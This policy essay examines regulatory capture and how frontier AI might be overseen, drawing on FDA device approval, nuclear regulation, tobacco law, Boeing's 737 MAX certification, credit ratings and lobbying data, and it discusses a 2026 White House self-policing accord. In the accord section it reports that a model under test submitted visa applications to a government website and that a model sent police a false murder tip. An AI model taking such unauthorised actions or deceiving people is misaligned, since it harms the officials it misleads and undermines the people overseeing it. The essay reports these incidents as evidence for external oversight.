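An AI approval system might therefore slow the leading developer most, at least at first. Whenever a model had a worrying new ability, the agency would have to invent a test for it, and developers a few months behind would already know the test.

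Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved some types of medical device into a less strictly regulated class, comparing them with similar types that it did not move. The FDA puts devices into three classes. High-risk devices in Class III generally need full approval based on clinical evidence, which cost companies an average of $75 million in one survey. Class II devices usually only have to be similar enough to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. For most Class I devices, the company only has to register its factory.

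| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| **New firms entering** | Up about 600%, from a very low base | Up 72% |
| **Patents** | More than doubled | Up about 62%, but not clearly different from chance in the preferred comparison |
| **Prices of related procedures** | No clear change | Down 32% |
| **Serious injuries and deaths** | No consistent change, but possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71%, and probably fewer deaths |

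When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least experience of the agency increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced firms. This is good evidence that premarket approval had been protecting incumbents, whether or not it was meant to.

Surprisingly, devices became safer with less regulation. Rogers attributes this mostly to lawsuits. A company whose device had gone through FDA review could often use that as a defence in court, and it lost the defence when the device moved to Class I. The improvement was concentrated in large companies, which have more to lose in court because small firms can escape large damages by going bankrupt. When the FDA relaxed rules in 2015 for devices that had already lost the legal defence, safety did not change.

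These results don't show that governments can safely drop approval for every product, because the FDA picked devices with relatively good safety records, and most of them were well understood. For riskier products, testing can help the market grow. A study of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, estimated that the European market would shrink significantly without any required testing, because doctors would not trust new models. According to a summary on LSE's blog, patients would have been best off if Europe had required trials 16 to 17 months longer than it did. Frontier models are more like a new stent than a soft contact lens, since people are still discovering how they fail. Rogers's results therefore support relaxing approval later more than they support never requiring it.

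### Nuclear power

A regulator can have trouble judging an industry it is also supposed to help. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote it and to keep it safe. Two years later, a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC initially withheld their report and gave the companies a construction permit anyway. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, but no one was injured.

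The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) seems to have favoured the nuclear industry, which did not need to capture it because Congress had ordered the agency to promote nuclear power as well as regulate its safety. The AEC was often keener on new reactors than the electricity companies were. Critics eventually persuaded Congress that one agency should not do both jobs. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC, gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and moved its research and promotion to another agency.

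The NRC inherited most of the AEC's regulatory staff, so the split did not transform regulation overnight. Rules had already become stricter in the early 1970s, partly because of a court ruling on environmental reviews. They became much stricter after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the NRC ordered expensive changes to existing plants as well as those under construction. (The industry also set up its own inspection body.)

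The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how much an approval requirement could hurt an incumbent. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each plant. The county government refused to take part because it did not believe people could evacuate the island in time. By the time the NRC granted a full licence in 1989, the electricity company had agreed to close the plant, which had cost well over $5 billion and never sold any electricity commercially.

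American companies cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about three decades. Regulation was only part of the reason. Interest rates were high, demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had predicted, and many companies managed construction badly. But it is hard to see how stricter rules helped the firms that sold reactors, because their own new products could not get approved either.

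Approval was difficult for entrants too. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a design that the NRC certified in 2023. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

The split seems to have been the right decision even if the NRC later became too cautious. An agency that promotes a technology has a reason to overlook its dangers, while one that only regulates gets little credit for the technology's benefits. To avoid both problems, a government might give an AI regulator no role in promoting AI but still require it to decide by a deadline and explain the harm its delays cause.

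### Tobacco and the products already on sale

Premarket approval favours incumbents most directly when it applies only to new products. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco, let cigarettes that were on the American market on 15 February 2007 stay there without review. A company with a newer product had to show either that the product was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one or that selling it was appropriate for protecting public health.

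Philip Morris, which made about half of the cigarettes sold in the United States, supported the law. Its main rivals opposed it, and some people called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's best-known brand. The law also restricted advertising, which makes it harder for a smaller brand to win over Marlboro smokers. Internal documents suggest that Philip Morris also hoped regulation would make it look more responsible and improve its position in lawsuits, according to a 2005 study by Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone.

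Major public health groups also supported the law, and one of them had negotiated with Philip Morris over an earlier version. The exemption for existing cigarettes benefited the company, but it also had a practical reason. No cigarette could pass a normal safety review, so reviewing all of them would have meant banning a product that tens of millions of Americans used. Congress was not willing to do that, and the law prohibits the FDA from banning cigarettes.

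The rules still had a perverse effect when the FDA extended them to e-cigarettes in 2016, because e-cigarette makers had to apply for approval while makers of the more dangerous traditional cigarettes did not. Companies submitted applications for millions of e-cigarette products, and the FDA turned down nearly all of them, often because of concerns about teenagers. By July 2025 it had authorised 39 products from just four companies. An incumbent with enough money can buy an entrant that already has approval, as Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, did in 2023 when it bought NJOY, one of the four, for about $2.75 billion.

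Unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, mostly from China, sold widely, so the approval requirement did not protect incumbents from all competition. Overall, the law fits Carpenter and Moss's idea of weak capture fairly well, because the public probably gained from having the FDA regulate tobacco, and would have gained more if the law had been tougher on the products that kill the most people.

An AI law could copy this mistake by exempting models released before a certain date. The exemption would help incumbents less than it helped Marlboro, because people buy the same cigarettes for decades but replace AI models within months. The rules for updates would probably matter more. If a developer could release each new model as "substantially equivalent" to its last one, an incumbent might never face a full review, while an entrant with no earlier model would face one immediately. A legislature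 could avoid both problems by giving existing models a deadline to pass the same tests as new ones, and by letting entrants compare their models with any developer's approved model.

### Could approval work for frontier models?

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered this in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They concluded that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, for several reasons:

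- A regulator would struggle to define the product. A pill has a fixed formula, but a developer can retrain a model, and users can connect it to new tools that let it do things the regulator never tested.
- Drug reviewers mostly know what sort of harm to look for and can estimate how likely it is. For some of the worst harms from AI, nobody can give a reliable probability.
- The harm could spread. A company can recall a bad drug, but it cannot recall a model that people have copied.
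- Several companies may share responsibility for one AI system, because one trains the model, another adapts it and a third runs it.

Testing would have trouble ruling out rare harms. If a product causes no harm in n independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate of harm is below 3/n. After 3,000 harmless trials, the rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. That might be acceptable for a drug that treats a serious disease, but a model that handles a billion requests a day could cause harm a million times a day. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, but people who want to misuse a model will look for cases the testers missed.

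Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether. They think regulators could learn from lighter AI rules, and that better model testing could solve some of these problems. The FDA also had to learn, as the requirement for well-controlled studies of effectiveness came 24 years after the 1938 law.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic, arguing that few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator would not have many to review. Its process starts before training, because even an unreleased model could do harm if the company used it internally or someone stole it. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission to train. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would state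 in writing how the developer may release it and what the developer must keep monitoring.

The proposal describes its own weaknesses. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to release, or reliable tests for each one. An agency could respond by demanding whatever it knows how to measure, which would burden developers without providing much of the intended protection. Requiring permission to train is also closer to licensing than reviewing finished models is, so it poses more risk to new entrants.

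### The proposals of 2026

The American state laws don't go this far, but the Senate draft from September comes closer, since it would let the federal government block unsafe models. It would cover only the most capable models, and according to Stan, a company could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes.

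A power to block differs somewhat from premarket approval. If the government has to act to stop a release, the draft would work more like the drug law of 1938 than that of 1962. A developer could go ahead if officials did nothing, so a slow or understaffed agency would not keep entrants out. But such an agency might also miss a dangerous model, especially if it had only a few weeks to review it. Amodei's suggestion that government could block training or releases also leaves open whether developers would need approval first. Altman and Brockman propose that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, which would put the burden on the developer, as the 1962 amendments did.

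The default matters because an AI regulator might not be as cautious as the FDA. Patients often don't know that an unapproved drug would help them, but a frontier developer knows what a delay costs and has the resources to complain. Politicians who worry about falling behind China would also have a reason to hold hearings about delays. If these pressures outweighed the fear of blame for a disaster, the agency would be more likely to approve dangerous models than to hold back safe ones.

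The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

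## Self-policing and oversight handed to private bodies

While the senators argued about who should run the safety tests, President Trump and several AI companies agreed that the companies would check themselves. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's official term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

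### What the companies promised

The accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", according to the long extracts in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
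2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. None of the four layers sends a report to the government or the public.

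The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to Gold and Talcott (2026) in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, but the accord sets no penalty for a breach. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

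The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still take legal action against a company that broke its promises, because it can sue businesses for deceiving customers and has often done so when companies violated their own published privacy policies. It could try the same argument against a company that told the public it had independent audits and then skipped them. But a company could probably avoid such a case by hiring a friendly auditor, because the accord doesn't define independence. It also doesn't specify who is qualified to audit or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these matters open. An auditor could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then approve its own work.

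Companies clearly influenced the accord. A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, and Stan cites reports that he went on to draft it. That influence doesn't make the accord capture. Trump already opposed binding rules, so without the accord the companies might have promised nothing. The accord would be corrosive capture if it replaced a stronger law, such as the one the senators were drafting. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

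### Voluntary but "not optional"

The White House changed its tone within two weeks. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, demanded that AI companies disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said in a statement (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

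It is unclear what makes the process compulsory. The statement cites no law and names no penalty. It mentions a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading companies, presumably the accord, but none of the accord's four layers involves telling the government about incidents. The demand also applies to all AI companies, including those that never signed. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls the demand "a striking assertion of federal authority" so soon after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system.

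The demand may still work, because the government has other ways to hurt a company that ignores it. Officials could cancel contracts or use export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June. But a company can't know what would trigger such a response, and officials could easily treat a favoured company more gently than a disliked one.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it discussed no new laws or rules. One of its leaders, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, will build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems. Another group will work on the accord.

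The visa applications also suggest why outsiders might want more than internal controls. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about four months after the first application, and told the State Department roughly two weeks later. It deserves some credit for reporting them, since the department apparently hadn't noticed. But self-policing works only if a company finds its own failures and chooses to reveal them.

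### Why governments delegate

Delegated oversight has advantages. Companies and specialist firms often know more about a technology than officials do, can pay experts more, and can change a test without waiting for a legislature. Delegation also saves the government money. In 2019 the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told senators that doing all of its aircraft certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

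An auditor that depends on the company it checks has a reason to go easy on it. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the job for ten years. Reporting a serious problem might cost it $10 million in future fees. If it stays quiet, there may be only a 5% chance that anyone finds out, so reporting makes financial sense only if getting caught would cost the auditor more than $200 million. An auditor with many clients has more to lose from a scandal, which could drive them all away, but one with only a few large clients can't afford to lose any by reporting problems.

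### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. Boeing employees had done much of the plane's certification work on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades. Under an older arrangement, the agency appointed these employees and they dealt directly with its engineers, but under the system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and its managers supervised them. The FAA also delegated more as the MAX project went on. Boeing's share of the plane's certification plans grew from about a third at the start to nearly nine-tenths by late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

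Investigators for the House transportation committee, whose final report came out in September 2020, found several ways in which this went wrong:

- In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees who represented the FAA agreed.
- A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would need about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test.
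- In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who did work for the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to hide MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

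Delegation was not the only cause, since the FAA had its own staff on the project who could have asked harder questions, and its managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. In January 2020 an expert committee recommended that the FAA continue delegating work to manufacturers, partly because flying had become extraordinarily safe while it did so. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the work, and made it illegal for their employers to interfere with them.

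Aerospace companies lobbied for more delegation, and Congress passed a law expanding it three weeks before the first crash. The law came too late to affect the MAX, which the FAA had approved in 2017. Boeing was also one of the biggest losers from the FAA's lax oversight. Corrosive capture can hurt the company that benefits from it if a disaster follows.

### Ratings that the seller paid for

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the early 1970s rating agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. American regulators meanwhile gave these private opinions some of the force of a government decision by writing ratings into their rules, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities.

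Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of them were later downgraded.

Bad forecasts explain some of this. The agencies' models greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and many banks believed in the securities enough to keep them. But the agencies also departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs, which are securities that repackage other debts. They found that a leading agency had often given the top rating to a larger share of a CDO than its main model supported. The CDOs where this excess was largest later suffered the most severe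 downgrades.

Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's waited until 1974. This gap lets researchers isolate the effect of who pays. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Standard & Poor's was stricter than Moody's while investors paid it. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds where it could expect higher fees or the issuer was weaker.

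Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up far better in 2008 than ratings of mortgage securities, even though issuers paid for both. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency loses little business if one of them leaves over a low rating. A small number of banks assembled most of the mortgage securities, and each could take a lot of business elsewhere. An auditor of frontier AI developers would be in a similar position to an agency rating mortgage securities, because there are so few developers.

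### The nuclear industry's inspectors

Many people consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the most successful example of self-policing. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979 in response to that year's accident at Three Mile Island, and it inspects their plants roughly every two years. Each inspection team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like.

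The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depends on the industry for its money, as the rating agencies do. But every operator belongs to it, and none can hire a more lenient inspector instead. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited INPO's success largely to the operators' shared fate. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so good operators had a strong reason to put pressure on bad ones.

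INPO put pressure on operators by grading each plant and revealing the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the worst performers had to face their peers. The grades also affected what operators paid for insurance. The federal regulator, the NRC, backed this system with its power to shut a plant.

That power proved necessary at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years with little effect. The NRC closed it in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the closure was costing the company money every day.

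The industry's record did improve. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period and new owners later ran many plants more efficiently. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught. Acid had eaten away the lid down to a thin steel lining, which was all that held in the pressure.

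AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' incentives, since a disaster caused by one developer's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They could also refuse to join an inspection body, just as Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign the accord. And the United States has no AI regulator equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

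### Markets for regulation

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more formal kind of delegation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the regulators rather than the AI companies.

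Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, a developer could voluntarily join a licensed private body of its choice, meet its safety and security standards, and submit to its audits. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models. Ball prefers this to relying on courts, which decide what a careful developer should have done only after the harm has happened, or on a government agency, which might struggle to keep up with the technology.

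Under Ball's proposal, people harmed by AI could no longer sue a certified developer for failing to prevent misuse. Developers want that protection, so the proposal could pass more easily than a mandate. But Rogers found that some medical devices became safer once their makers lost a legal defence, and Ball's certificates would create a somewhat similar one. The public would be worse off unless certification made developers more careful than the threat of lawsuits does.

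The protection covers only misuse by other people, so it probably wouldn't help a developer whose model filed false visa applications during the developer's own tests.

### How to pay a private regulator

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both eyes open* that paying private regulators for each violation they catch, to keep them alert, could backfire. They use evolutionary game theory to model AI companies, which can act safely or cut corners, and private regulators, which can invest in good inspections or do cheap ones. In the model, companies and regulators copy whatever strategy has been earning the most among their peers.

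Companies learn how thorough their regulators are, and they behave well under a thorough regulator and cut corners under a careless one. Both regulators then catch nothing, the first because there is nothing to catch and the second because it isn't looking properly.

In a simplified version with hypothetical numbers, thorough inspection costs a regulator $2 million a year more than careless inspection. Under the first scheme, the government pays $10 million for each violation caught. Under the second, the government pays $5 million a year but withholds the fee if it discovers that the regulator missed a violation. When there is a violation to miss, this happens half the time.

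| | Thorough regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment per violation caught** | −$2 million | $0 |
| **Fee withheld after a miss** | $3 million | $2.5 million on average |

Under the first scheme, careless regulators do better, so others copy them and companies stop behaving safely. Under the second, thoroughness pays. Bova and colleagues call payments of this second kind "vigilant incentives". In the simplified version, they work when

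F × d > c

Here F is the fee, d is the chance that the government discovers a missed violation, and c is the extra cost of being thorough. If d were 10% instead of 50%, the fee would have to exceed $20 million. The government therefore needs either a large budget or enough expertise to catch the regulators' mistakes, even though lack of expertise was one of its main reasons for delegating. It also has to catch those mistakes before they lead to a catastrophe, because withholding a fee afterward would do little to help.

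An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the general idea. The state required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and double-checked some of their readings. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show which mattered most, but all of them could apply to AI audits.

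### Competing to be lenient

Both Ball's proposal and regulatory markets let the developer choose its regulator. A private regulator could attract developers by being cheaper or more competent, but also by requiring less of them.

In other industries, private evaluators have been more lenient when they faced more competition. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Testing stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and stations that failed a car were more likely to lose its owner as a customer.

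Ball's main safeguard is to make choosing a lenient regulator risky for developers. The government would license only bodies that could show competence and independence from the industry, and it would audit them. If a body ignored violations, it could lose its licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection from lawsuits. Suppose that protection is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and a lenient regulator would save it $20 million a year in safety work. The developer should choose the strict regulator if the lenient one's chance of losing its licence that year is more than 10 percentage points higher.

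Few governments have carried out a threat like this against an important private checker. After the crashes, the FAA took back the final inspection of each new MAX but never ended Boeing's delegation as a whole. None of the big rating agencies lost its official status after 2008. Withdrawing an AI regulator's licence would be especially awkward if the regulator had certified most of the frontier developers, because they would all be exposed to lawsuits at once. Smaller penalties, such as fines or suspending a body's right to take new customers, would be easier to use and so more credible.

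A legislature could also stop developers from choosing their regulator by assigning regulators at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or by having a single body like INPO. A single body would prevent shopping for leniency, but it would be dangerous if established developers ran it. Most states had adopted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' safety code by the 1970s, when an employee of a company that made boiler safety devices helped get the society to issue a letter implying that a newcomer's device was unsafe. The company's salespeople used the letter against the newcomer, which eventually went out of business. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. Developers who write their own industry's safety standards would have the same opportunity. A single body would therefore need a board without a developer majority and a way for newcomers to appeal.

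## How AI companies influence the people who write the rules

One employee in the right position was able to use an engineering society's boiler code against a newcomer. AI companies have many other ways to influence the people who write rules, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and funding research. The evidence on these is uneven. A company's spending on lobbying in Washington is public, but the effect of that spending is much harder to determine.

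### What experts saw in early 2024

A lot of influence happens in private, so Wei and colleagues asked people likely to have seen some of it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with US-based congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewer showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

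| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| **Advocacy** | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| **Academic capture** | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| **Information management** | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps the company | 9 |
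| **Cultural capture through status** | Policymakers deferring to executives because they admire them or assume they know best | 7 |
| **Media capture** | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

These numbers measure how often experts mentioned a channel, which may differ from how much it affects policy. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers.

Most of the experts worried about weak rules, and only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors. Two of the three doubted this was happening. One said AI developers had not yet turned their products into a successful business. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts also did not think industry had already captured US policy.

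Some of this is out of date. The leading developers now sell their models on a huge scale, so they have a market to protect. In early 2024 no rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, but some now are, so companies can try to influence enforcement too. The AI industry has also put more money into elections. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence, but by July 2026 the industry had committed at least $265 million to super PACs, according to Quartz (2026). Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

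### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify industry influence using news coverage. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and noted which mechanisms it described, finding 249 instances in total. The most common kinds were trying to shape public debate and breaking or stretching existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

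A count of news articles can show that journalists have reported a kind of behaviour, but not how common it is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection that the researchers had built around regulation and capture. It appeared in only 3% of the other 75, which they found through a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The difference reflects how the researchers chose the articles. Routine lobbying is also rarely news, and lobbying that quietly succeeds may never be reported.

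The labels also depend on judgement. Working separately, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have chosen different labels.

Many of the mechanisms are also only attempts to influence policy, and some, such as ignoring a privacy law, don't need to involve policymakers at all. Under the two-part test, none of the 249 instances counts as capture until someone shows that it led to a policy that harmed the public. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, although they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for than as proof of capture.

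### Lobbying money

American companies that lobby the federal government have to report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they lobbied on. They don't have to name the officials they met or say what they asked for. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a company generally don't have to register as its lobbyists, so a chief executive's phone call to the president may not appear in the records.

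Press reports of the filings, including those by Quartz and by Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, give these totals for April to June 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying in the quarter |
|---|---|
| **Meta** | $5.99 million |
| **Google** | $3.57 million |
| **Anthropic** | $1.97 million |
| **Nvidia** | $1.25 million |
| **OpenAI** | $1.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million from July to September, again the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in those months, 23% more than in the previous quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review by a watchdog group. (POGO seems to count spending differently from the press. Its figures imply about $6.1 million for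 the three companies in the previous quarter, when the amounts in the table add up to $4.4 million.)

Lobbying has grown fastest at the specialist AI companies. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbyists in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, which Fortune (2026) calculated as one for every two members of Congress.

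The totals for the older companies overstate their lobbying on AI. Early in 2026, Microsoft also lobbied on tax and digital trade, and Meta on encryption, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The money also isn't all spent on the same goals. POGO points out that some companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Some industries also lobby against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, Bloomberg Government found.

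Even a few million dollars may matter. If a proposed law would cost a company $10 billion, spending $8 million to fight it is worthwhile even if that lowers the law's chances of passing by only a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody could detect an effect that small, so the company might be buying influence without leaving evidence.

High spending doesn't prove influence, because companies lobby more when they are in trouble. Anthropic spent a record amount on lobbying in the same quarter that the Commerce Department forced it to cut off access to its new models. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company's lobbyists had met Commerce Department officials that quarter and that export controls were among their main subjects.

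There is better evidence that industry gets more access than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite counts showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. They also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Outsiders can't easily check this when the filings don't record what a company asked for.

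### Who brings evidence to regulators

When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and consider them before deciding. In theory, a company could gain control of this process by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match, a tactic scholars call information capture.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little sign of this. They gathered comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments and copies from mass campaigns. They used language models to identify the sources each comment cited, then compared kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

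| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Businesses** | 4.0 | – |
| **Individuals** | 2.5 | About 40% fewer |
| **Trade associations and coalitions** | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| **Government bodies** | 8.6 | Between five and six times as many |
| **Civil society groups** | 9.3 | More than three times as many |
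| **Universities** | 9.6 | About eight times as many |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two may divide the work, with associations making the legal arguments.

They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Only 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities.

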